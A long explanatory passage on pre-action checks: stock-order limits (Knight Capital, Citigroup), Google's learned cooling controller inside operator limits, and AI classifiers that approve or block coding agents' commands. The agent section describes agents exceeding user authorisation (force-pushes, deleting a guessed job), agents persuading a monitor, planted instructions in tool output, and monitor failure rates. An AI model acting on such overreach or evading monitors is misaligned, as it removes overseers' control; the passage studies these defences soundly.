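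The question matters again because extra versions are now easy to produce with language models. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started using them to write many programs from one specification. Versions written by the same model may share even more mistakes than those written by 27 different students. Testing can reveal some of this overlap, but Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

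## Stock markets: limits that every order must pass

The checks on stock orders avoid part of this problem by being much simpler than the programs they check. A trading program may use a neural network and thousands of streams of data to decide what to buy. The gate only compares the order's price, its size and a few running totals with limits that people set in advance, so it has little chance of repeating the program's mistakes. It doesn't need to judge whether the trade is wise or model how the market will respond. If an order fails, the gate doesn't send it, which usually leaves the firm's holdings unchanged.

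### What the Market Access Rule requires

Investors normally reach a US stock exchange through a broker. By 2010 some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identification code. This was faster and cheaper, and it helped customers keep their strategies private. In some cases nobody checked the orders first, a practice known as "naked" access. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) pointed out that a broker could then be unaware of trading for which it was legally responsible. In the SEC's example, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

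The SEC ended naked access with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which it adopted in November 2010. The broker must have controls reasonably designed to block an order before it reaches the exchange if

- it would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, counting all their orders together,
- its price or size is outside set limits, either alone or with other orders over a short period,
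- it appears to duplicate another order, or
- it would break a regulation that applies before the order is sent, or a restriction on what the customer may trade.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, so a customer whose program has gone wrong can't loosen them. However, the broker may hand some checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and is better placed to run them. The broker must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

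The rule aims for what security engineers call *complete mediation*, which means that no action can take effect without passing a check. It applies equally to orders written by a person, a fixed program or a learned model.

The EU's counterpart is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. The UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Article 15 specifies the required limits in more detail than the US rule does. Firms must limit each order's price, value and number of shares, as well as the number of messages they send, including changes and cancellations. They must also have a throttle that switches a trading system off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A firm may send an order that its gate has blocked only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management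 function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it.

### Why a limit on each order is not enough

Suppose a gate blocks any order above $1 million. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each to buy $1 million of shares. After ten seconds, all 10,000 orders have passed and the firm has agreed to buy $10 billion of shares.

A cumulative limit of $50 million would stop the program after 50 orders if the gate counts each order when sending it. If the gate counts only completed trades, and each confirmation takes half a second to arrive, the program will have sent 500 orders worth $500 million before the gate counts the first. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to include every order in the calculation immediately.

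The firm must also decide which total to limit. A market maker, which buys and sells all day and earns the difference in price, might buy $1 million of a stock 5,000 times and sell it 5,000 times. It too has traded $10 billion, but its position, which is what it holds or owes at any moment, is zero at the end of the day. A limit on total trading would block this harmless business, while a limit on the position would let it continue.

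### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares and had been subject to the Market Access Rule for about a year when its software went wrong. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg once the parent order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

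In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

On 1 August, 212 parent orders with that flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owing $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

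The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of a single order would probably not have helped. Knight checked for mistaken orders before they reached SMARS, but SMARS itself created the bad ones. A gate has to come after the last program that can create or alter an action. Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Another part of its system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but did not pass this on to SMARS.

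The other controls failed for different reasons:

| Control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | Did not cover orders received before the market opened for the opening auction, which included the 212 |
| $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected | Had no link to order entry |
| Position limits for some trading groups | Ignored orders that had not yet traded |
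| Capital limit for the whole firm | No automatic control blocked orders that would exceed one |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | Relied on staff to notice a problem, did not show the limits, and lagged in heavy trading |

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its $2 million limit almost at once. A limit for the whole firm would have been much higher, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds, with a loss of roughly $7 million if Knight had lost money at the same rate. Such a limit has to add the shares a firm owns to the shares it owes, because if it subtracted one from the other, Knight's $6.65 billion of positions would have counted as $350 million.

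Staff had several chances to intervene. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent employees 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw the positions growing. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

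Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the Market Access Rule, according to SEC (2013). Its own reviewers had concluded that it complied with the rule. They had listed the controls and confirmed that each worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Ten months before the failure, a trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on leftover test data. Knight responded with changes aimed at that system and did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

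The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), published later by the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), describes a check that closely fits Knight's case. It says firms should limit parent orders as well as child orders, and check that the child orders together don't exceed the parent order, in case the program that splits the parent order gets stuck in a loop.

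### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading company had many limits at order entry but lacked the most important one. Some of the limits were *hard blocks*, which a trader could not override, and others were *soft blocks*, which a trader could dismiss. The UK's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated.

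According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader then looked at a box that was supposed to show the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting that number and continued. Other boxes on the screen showed the true value.

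The trader then saw a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them were hard blocks. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft blocks at once, and overrode them without reading the whole list. One soft block was for baskets worth more than $100 million. This basket was far above that threshold, but without a price, the warning stated only that the value could not be found. A final box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The PRA concluded that traders could easily click through the pop-ups. Programmers also get into the habit of clicking through when they approve an AI agent's commands.

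| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

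The hard blocks limited each order to $2 billion and 200 million shares. With 349 stocks in the basket, orders that each met the dollar limit could have totalled $698 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had a $4 billion hard block on the total value of a basket, which would have cancelled every order. Citigroup introduced that block in 2013 but never extended it to London. A hard block that compared each order with the usual daily trading in that stock would also have cancelled every order, but in London it covered only orders that took a different route to the market.

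In about 14 minutes, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, or 0.3% of the mistaken basket. It sold so little partly because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the orders over the day, and partly because other controls suspended most of them. One control, which suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from where it had been when the order arrived, suspended only eight orders. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

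The team that normally watched for alerts was on leave. The desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders, although it was calling other desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team sent an email about 20 minutes after the trader found the mistake and cancelled the orders.

Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares was just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, calls the PRA's case its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

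Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup added the $4 billion limit on baskets in London and cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million. A basket nearly 70 times the size the trader intended could still pass the basket limit, so stopping smaller mistakes depends partly on the other limits and on traders heeding soft blocks.

Blocking an order can also cause a loss. The PRA describes a 2018 incident at Citigroup, when a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank. Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price, so the two orders should have cancelled out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two, and sent an order for 2 million shares with no price limit. They didn't see that the sale had also been rejected until after the closing auction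 had ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange applied its limit correctly to each order, but the purchase was safe only if the sale also went through.

### Keeping the limits useful

Regulators let firms choose most of the numbers in these limits, and many of the problems regulators find involve how firms choose and maintain those numbers.

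The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, lists such failings in its 2026 oversight report. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, the chapter on these checks, some brokers set limits that were unreasonable for their business or could not show why they had chosen them. Some had inadequate procedures for making sure that temporary increases ended, a problem similar to Citigroup's 15% threshold. Others

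- left certain types of order out of their price checks,
- ran several separate control systems without considering their combined results, or
- let an exchange or other trading venue set their financial limits for them.

For example, a customer who can send orders through five systems that each allow $50 million has a real limit of $250 million. FINRA's list doesn't show how many firms had each failing.

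The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) was more positive. All ten firms it examined had adequate checks before trading, and many ran them on an internal server that blocked any order that broke a limit. But at some firms it was unclear who was responsible for the limits, and some compliance staff did not understand well how the limits worked.

ESMA issued its non-binding briefing in response to problems it found in a 2024 review of these controls. Firms covered by RTS 6 must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks with lower thresholds. Traders shouldn't be able to get around a hard block by splitting the order. ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step to override a soft block, such as retyping the order. This would have given the Citigroup trader another chance to notice that they had filled in the wrong box.

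### Orders that begin with an AI model

Neither Knight's router nor Citigroup's trader was an AI system, but some firms now use AI in their trading. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by FMSB, a standards body run by trading firms, describes price, size and position limits as "independent gateway controls" outside the AI. FMSB argues that attempts to explain a complex model's reasoning will reach practical limits, so firms should focus on monitoring and independently checking its outputs.

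FMSB found that firms mostly use AI for parts of a larger system, such as forecasting prices or choosing an exchange, and that people still supervise the trading. It did not believe that anyone was using generative AI to trade directly. However, ESMA reported in a briefing the same month that some firms use advanced AI, which may include generative AI, to produce trading signals that conventional programs turn into orders, often without human intervention. The two accounts are compatible if the AI produces the signal and a conventional program writes the order, but the AI can still determine what the firm buys.

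ESMA advises firms to consider the full range of signals a model might produce when they set their limits. Limits based on an old program's orders may not suit a new model, which could trade different stocks or react differently to a sudden fall in prices. ESMA also says firms should consider retesting their trading systems after changes such as retraining a model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI trading as high-risk, though the EU reviews its list of high-risk uses each year.

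Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, predicted in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026) that AI agents would "coordinate and transact" rather than only support decisions. He said responsibility for regulated activities must remain clear, but did not announce new limits on the orders such agents could send.

### What a check on orders cannot see

A broker's gate checks only the orders that pass through that broker. Suppose 200 firms each have a position limit of $100 million, and the same news leads each to sell $50 million of shares within a minute. Every firm is at half its limit, but together they have sold $10 billion, as much as the faulty program in the earlier example traded. Firms that use similar models or data may be more likely to sell at the same time. FMSB considers the wider risks from interacting autonomous AI systems to be "not yet a reality", and its review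 concentrates on risks within individual firms.

An exchange sees the orders from all its members. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, which comes from EU rules, requires exchanges to run their own checks on the price and size of each order. But those checks would pass the 200 firms' orders too, if each order was an ordinary size. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires exchanges to have ways to manage volatility, such as pausing trading when prices move too far. A pause can interrupt a crash, but the trades that led to it still stand unless the exchange cancels them.

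Order checks can also miss deliberate manipulation. In spoofing, for example, a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders they plan to cancel. Suppose the best offer to buy a stock is $10.00 and a trader wants to sell 10,000 shares. The trader first places ten orders to buy 5,000 shares each at slightly lower prices. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their offers to $10.04. The trader sells at that price, gaining an extra $400, and cancels the ten orders. All of the orders have normal prices and sizes, and the trader sends only 21 messages, too few to reach any reasonable message limit. The buy orders are illegal because of the trader's intention, which the gate can't determine from the orders themselves.

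Firms and regulators instead look for suspicious patterns across many orders, usually after the trades have happened. The FCA separately fined Citigroup's London trading company £12.6 million for gaps in this kind of surveillance. Rathi said in June 2026 that the FCA, which receives a billion rows of data a day, was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets.

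## Data-centre cooling: a learned controller inside operators' limits

Google's cooling system uses neural networks to forecast the effect of each possible action, and it releases only actions that satisfy limits set by the plant's operators. The limits are simple, but checking a command against them requires a forecast. Slowing a pump, for example, may or may not leave the servers too warm fifteen minutes later. A broker's gate can rely on simple arithmetic because every order contains its own price and size.

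Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. In a typical large plant, chilled water carries the heat away, refrigeration machines called chillers cool the water again, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. The main controller sets targets called *setpoints*, such as a water temperature of 45°F, and simpler controllers adjust each machine to meet them. Choosing good setpoints is hard because the machines affect one another. For example, running the cooling towers harder uses more power but lets the chillers use less.

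### From advice to direct control

At first, Google's AI only recommended cooling settings, which staff reviewed and carried out. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a group of neural networks that produced these recommendations to save energy. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommendations would keep the plant within its limits.

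In a test on a live data centre, Google measured a 40% fall in the energy used for cooling. This cut the building's overhead, which is all the energy that doesn't go to the computing equipment, by 15%. If the computers used 100 MW and the overhead was 12 MW, the saving would be 1.8 MW, or 1.6% of the building's total.

Operators told the developers that they had learned from the advice but that following it took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several Google data centres. Google reported that, compared with the historical level, the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% lower at launch and about 30% lower nine months later. Google had restricted the AI to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety.

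These two results are hard to compare. The first came from turning the recommendations on and off at one site. The second was a comparison with past performance, so changes in weather or equipment may have contributed to it. Google made both measurements itself. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the 40% figure because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

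### One five-minute cycle

Gamble and Gao describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. The system collects readings from thousands of sensors and sends them to the AI in the cloud.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The AI discards actions when it has low confidence that they are good.
4. It checks actions against the operators' safety limits and chooses the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
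5. It sends that action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a separate set of limits.
6. The local system carries out the action. If the AI has to give up control, the plant's conventional rules take over.

Google calls the checks in steps 4 and 5 *two-layer verification*. Only the local check is separate from the proposer, so it can stop an out-of-range command even if the cloud software has a fault. But if it only compares commands with fixed ranges, it could approve a setting that is normally allowed but wrong for a hot afternoon. Gamble and Gao don't give the limits or say how often the local system rejects an action.

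Two-layer verification is one of eight safety mechanisms, all of which Google has named:

| When it applies | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Before an action takes effect | Confidence estimates; two-layer verification |
| While the AI is in control | Continuous monitoring for broken limits; constant communication between the cloud and the plant |
| When the AI gives up control | Automatic switch to a neutral state if the AI breaks a limit; smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes; conventional rules as a backup; human override at any time |

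The automatic switch happens after the AI has broken a limit. Auto GCAS can't wait that long, because its limit is the ground.

### Screening actions by forecast and confidence

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe this kind of screening in more detail in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted an algorithm similar to Google's for use in commercial buildings. It uses ten neural networks with the same design and training data, but each starts from different random values and is trained on the data in a different order. For each possible action, the networks predict the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the most extreme value each monitored reading will reach.

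For an upper limit *L*, the controller rejects an action if

*m* + *s* > *L*,

where *m* is the average of the ten predictions and *s* is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they disagree. It normally chooses the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use *plus* disagreement. About 5% of the time it explores, favouring actions with a low predicted energy use *minus* disagreement. These actions might turn out well, and trying them produces useful data.

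Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F, and the controller is considering four actions:

| Action | Predicted peak temperature, with disagreement | Predicted power, with disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43.6 ± 0.3°F | 510 ± 10 kW | Allowed |
| B | 44.3 ± 0.4°F | 480 ± 15 kW | Normally chosen |
| C | 43.9 ± 1.6°F | 450 ± 40 kW | Rejected |
| D | 44.2 ± 0.5°F | 470 ± 60 kW | Favoured when exploring |

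The controller rejects C even though its predicted temperature is lower than B's, because the networks' predictions for C differ so much that its total is 45.5°F.

This is a modest safety margin. Even if the disagreement measured the forecast's error perfectly and the errors followed a bell curve, an action that only just passed would break the limit about 16% of the time. The networks can also agree on a wrong forecast, much as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same cases. This is most likely when the controller proposes a new kind of action, because the networks were trained on little data about it.

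Searching for the best action makes the problem worse. The controller considers up to 100,000 actions at a time. If the energy forecast is far too low for one in a thousand of them, 100 actions look much better than they are, and the controller will tend to pick one of those. It can also favour actions whose temperature forecast is too low, since warmer water often takes less energy to produce.

### The experiment in two commercial plants

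Luo and colleagues, of DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, tested their controller at two sites. One was a chiller plant serving several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller and the plant's usual rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling.

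The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. Engineers had already tuned the rule-based controllers, so the savings at an ordinary plant might be larger. But the tests took place between the hot and cold seasons, and the savings were smaller at times of high heat and demand, when the machines had little spare capacity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the results as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment.

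The learned controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. It could guarantee the action limits, such as keeping a chiller's setpoint between 40 and 52°F, by checking the command. For the sensor limits, it relied on a forecast of the readings. It kept within those limits most of the time, at about the same rate as the rule-based controller, which also broke some limits that the team had set too tightly. The building's management system ran further checks and could change an action. If no action passed the screening, or the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, the rule-based controller took over.

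The hardest problem to notice was that the networks' forecasts did not depend on the actions. The rule-based controller had made much the same choices every day, so its records contained little evidence about the effects of other choices. The networks therefore learned to predict the readings from weather and demand alone. Their average error was low, but their forecasts were useless for comparing actions. The confidence check might not have caught this either, because ten networks can agree closely even when none of their forecasts depends on the action.

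The team found the fault by changing one action at a time in the networks' input and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers should use more power than running one when demand is low. As part of the solution, the team trained the networks only on data from the learned controller, even though the rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much.

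Writing down the limits was also difficult. The plant managers could easily recognise unacceptable situations but had never needed to list them all in advance. Some limits conflicted, leaving the controller with no permitted action. The team found false rejections by looking for actions that the rule-based controller had taken and that the learned controller would have chosen if its limits had allowed them. The team then relaxed those limits.

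Some decisions had effects beyond the 15-minute forecast. Each chiller could switch on and off at most once every two hours, so one could be turned off only if the others could provide enough cooling for that long. The team used fixed rules for this decision instead.

Sensors also caused trouble. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the main water pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still get a reading of 45°F in the pipe. Luo and colleagues consider this a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor. But if the pipe sensor was the wrong one, the water was really 2°F over the limit, and a gate that used the same sensor would have missed the violation.

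### Why a wrong forecast can be tolerable

A cooling plant can tolerate some bad forecasts because its temperature changes slowly and its sensors soon reveal the mistake. Operators can also set the limit well below the temperature that would harm equipment, which leaves time for the fallback to work. Luo and colleagues note that small violations were acceptable in their buildings.

The safety margin depends on how fast the temperature rises and how long the fallback takes to stop it. Suppose a bad action warms the air reaching the servers by 0.2°C a minute. If the next check is five minutes away and the fallback then needs ten minutes to stop the rise, the air warms by 3°C. A limit of 27°C would therefore protect servers that can tolerate 30°C, however wrong the forecast was, provided the sensors are accurate and the air warms no faster than this. A five-minute cycle would have been too slow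 for the F-16 over Arizona, which had only seconds.

Slow changes also let a controller learn on real equipment. Lazic and Boutilier (2018), in *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control*, report that a controller with little prior knowledge could safely regulate the temperature and airflow on a server floor after a few hours of exploration.

This advantage may shrink as racks draw more power. In Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues' *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, the most common design was still 4–5 kilowatts per rack of servers, but 24% of operators had some racks of 30 kilowatts or more, up from 19% a year earlier. A rack that gives off six times as much heat into the same amount of air warms it six times as fast if the cooling falls short by the same proportion. The 3°C rise in the example would become 18°C, so the plant would need faster checks, a faster fallback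 or a much larger margin.

### Learned cooling control in 2025 and 2026

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that Chinese researchers and a data-centre company ran in a working data centre. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, they measured energy savings of 14–21% in the cooling system and found no violations of its safety or operating limits.

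Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, rely more on physics for their forecast. Their design tests each proposed action in a computer model of the plant, which engineers build from physical equations and adjust with real data. If an action would break a limit, the gate changes it to the nearest safe one. An expert can also review the final choice. The design cut energy use by up to 4.09% and kept temperature and humidity within their limits, but it was tested only in the same computer model that was used to train the controllers. The model's average error in predicting the plant's total power was 1.86%, almost half the maximum saving.

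Developers can also build physical knowledge into a learned forecast. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes a model that can never predict a fall in cooling power when the heat load or coolant flow rises. This prevents one kind of false pattern from making an unsafe action look good. Correcting the controller's actions also seems to work better than only penalising it during training. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, cites a system that learned by imitation, had its actions corrected afterwards, and broke temperature limits far less often than one that relied on penalties.

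Operators can run a controller in "shadow mode" before giving it any control over a plant. *LC-Opt* (2025) includes this step in its plan for moving from simulation to real use. The controller receives live data and chooses actions, but the system only records them for comparison with the existing controller's choices. This can reveal false rejections and strange proposals without risk, though it can't show how the plant would have responded to the new actions.

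Companies are still running trials. NTT Data and the cooling manufacturer Daikin planned to start one in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are often hard to compare and may not predict savings at other sites. Few organisations publish their results, partly because they don't want to help competitors.

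Most operators remain reluctant to hand over control. In Donnellan and colleagues' survey, 31% would let a suitably trained AI choose settings such as cooling setpoints within fixed ranges, down from 35% in 2025. Only 16% would let it reconfigure mechanical and electrical equipment.

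## Software agents: a classifier that judges each command

A coding agent is an AI program that edits code, runs tests and manages files for a programmer. It does much of its work by sending commands to a *shell*, the program through which people control a computer by typing text. These commands can do anything from listing the files in a folder to deleting a company's database, so nobody can write down a limit for the agent comparable to the temperature limits that operators can set for a cooling plant.

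The text of a command often doesn't reveal its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which runs whatever steps the project's build file lists under "clean". Those steps delete a folder of temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another, so a gate that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

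Even when a command's effect is known, the classifier has to judge whether the user authorised it, as well as whether it could do harm. Deleting 40 files is harmless if the user asked the agent to delete them, but may be a disaster if they belong to a colleague.

Since March 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has had a gate that attempts both. In *auto mode*, an AI model called the classifier reviews the agent's commands in place of the user. Auto mode began as a research preview for business teams, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on four subscription plans, and Anthropic has since made it the default for interactive sessions on all plans in newer versions of the program.

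### Which actions reach the classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published at the launch, divides the agent's actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user has chosen always to allow | Go ahead without review |
| 2 | Creating or editing files inside the project folder | Go ahead without review |
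| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder | The classifier decides |

The second tier relies on edits being reversible. Programmers usually keep a project under version control, which records successive versions of each file, so the user can inspect and undo an edit later. Reviewing every edit would also slow the agent down.

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode sets the broadest rules aside while it is on, because otherwise the commands most capable of causing damage would pass at the first tier and never reach the classifier.

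### What the classifier reads

The classifier has a fast stage and a slow stage. The fast stage answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and go ahead. If it flags an action, the slow stage takes the same information, reasons step by step and gives the final verdict.

The classifier is instructed to judge an action by its actual effect. If the agent writes a script and runs it, for example, the classifier should judge the contents of the script. It compares the action with more than twenty rules on matters such as irreversible deletion, switching off logs and sending data to outsiders. It then considers a short list of exceptions and, last, what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose to do by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

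Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a dangerous command, for instance by writing that the user had "implicitly approved" a deletion. It also removes the output of earlier commands, such as the text of files and web pages, because an attacker may have planted instructions there. A separate program scans this output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if it looks like an attack. When Anthropic included the explanations and outputs, the classifier did worse on a test set of real mistakes. When it removed the user's messages too, the classifier approved the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

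Without the outputs, the classifier can lack information it needs to judge a command. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked up the jobs on a shared group of computers, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A classifier judging that command receives a job number that the user never mentioned. It can't tell whether the agent found the number or made it up, or whose job it is, so auto mode should block the command. Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing context. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, for example, the classifier now receives a list of those changes.

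Authorisation becomes harder to trace when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its task where a user's message would normally be, so the first agent's request appears to have the user's authority. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the user's real messages are still available. It also reviews everything the second agent did before its results return to the first.

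### What follows a rejection

When the classifier rejects an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three rejections in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode escalates to the user. If no user is present, the program stops.

False rejections do less harm if the agent can continue after them, which matters in long sessions. If the classifier wrongly rejects 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a session with 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false rejection. An agent that had to stop after each rejection would therefore often fail to finish its task.

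### The March results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before launch. The "overeager" cases are real ones in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user would have approved.

| Test | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False rejections in 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unsafe approvals in 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Unsafe approvals in 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

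The slow stage removes about 95% of the false rejections but more than doubles the unsafe approvals. If ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous, adding the slow stage would prevent about 810 false rejections and let through about one more dangerous action. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage that action does.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use and the least certain. It represents about nine unsafe approvals in 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

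Anthropic considers the classifier a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission checks, because it stops most dangerous actions. It calls the classifier "arguably a regression" for people who carefully read every command.

### Danger and consent

In most of the unsafe approvals that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to shared code), and the agent might propose a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. The command is related to the request, but the user never agreed to lose any history. The classifier could also wrongly treat an earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. A gate avoids this mistake if it ties each approval to one exact action.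 Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. Many were vague about which targets they meant, and the targets the agent was allowed to touch closely resembled the ones it wasn't. Auto mode approved 81% of the 142 unsafe actions.

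Part of the reason was that 37% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. In these tasks the project folder held the records of a running system, so it was much less safe to assume that a user could review and undo an edit later. The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it judged, approving 70% of the unsafe ones and rejecting 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, while Anthropic's cases came from everyday work.

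### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a comparable gate for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a set of technical limits on which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It can act freely within those limits but must ask permission to go beyond them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the gate only changes who answers these requests, with a separate AI agent replacing the user, and leaves the sandbox the same.

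*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without Auto-review, the user would have been interrupted 720 times instead of three.

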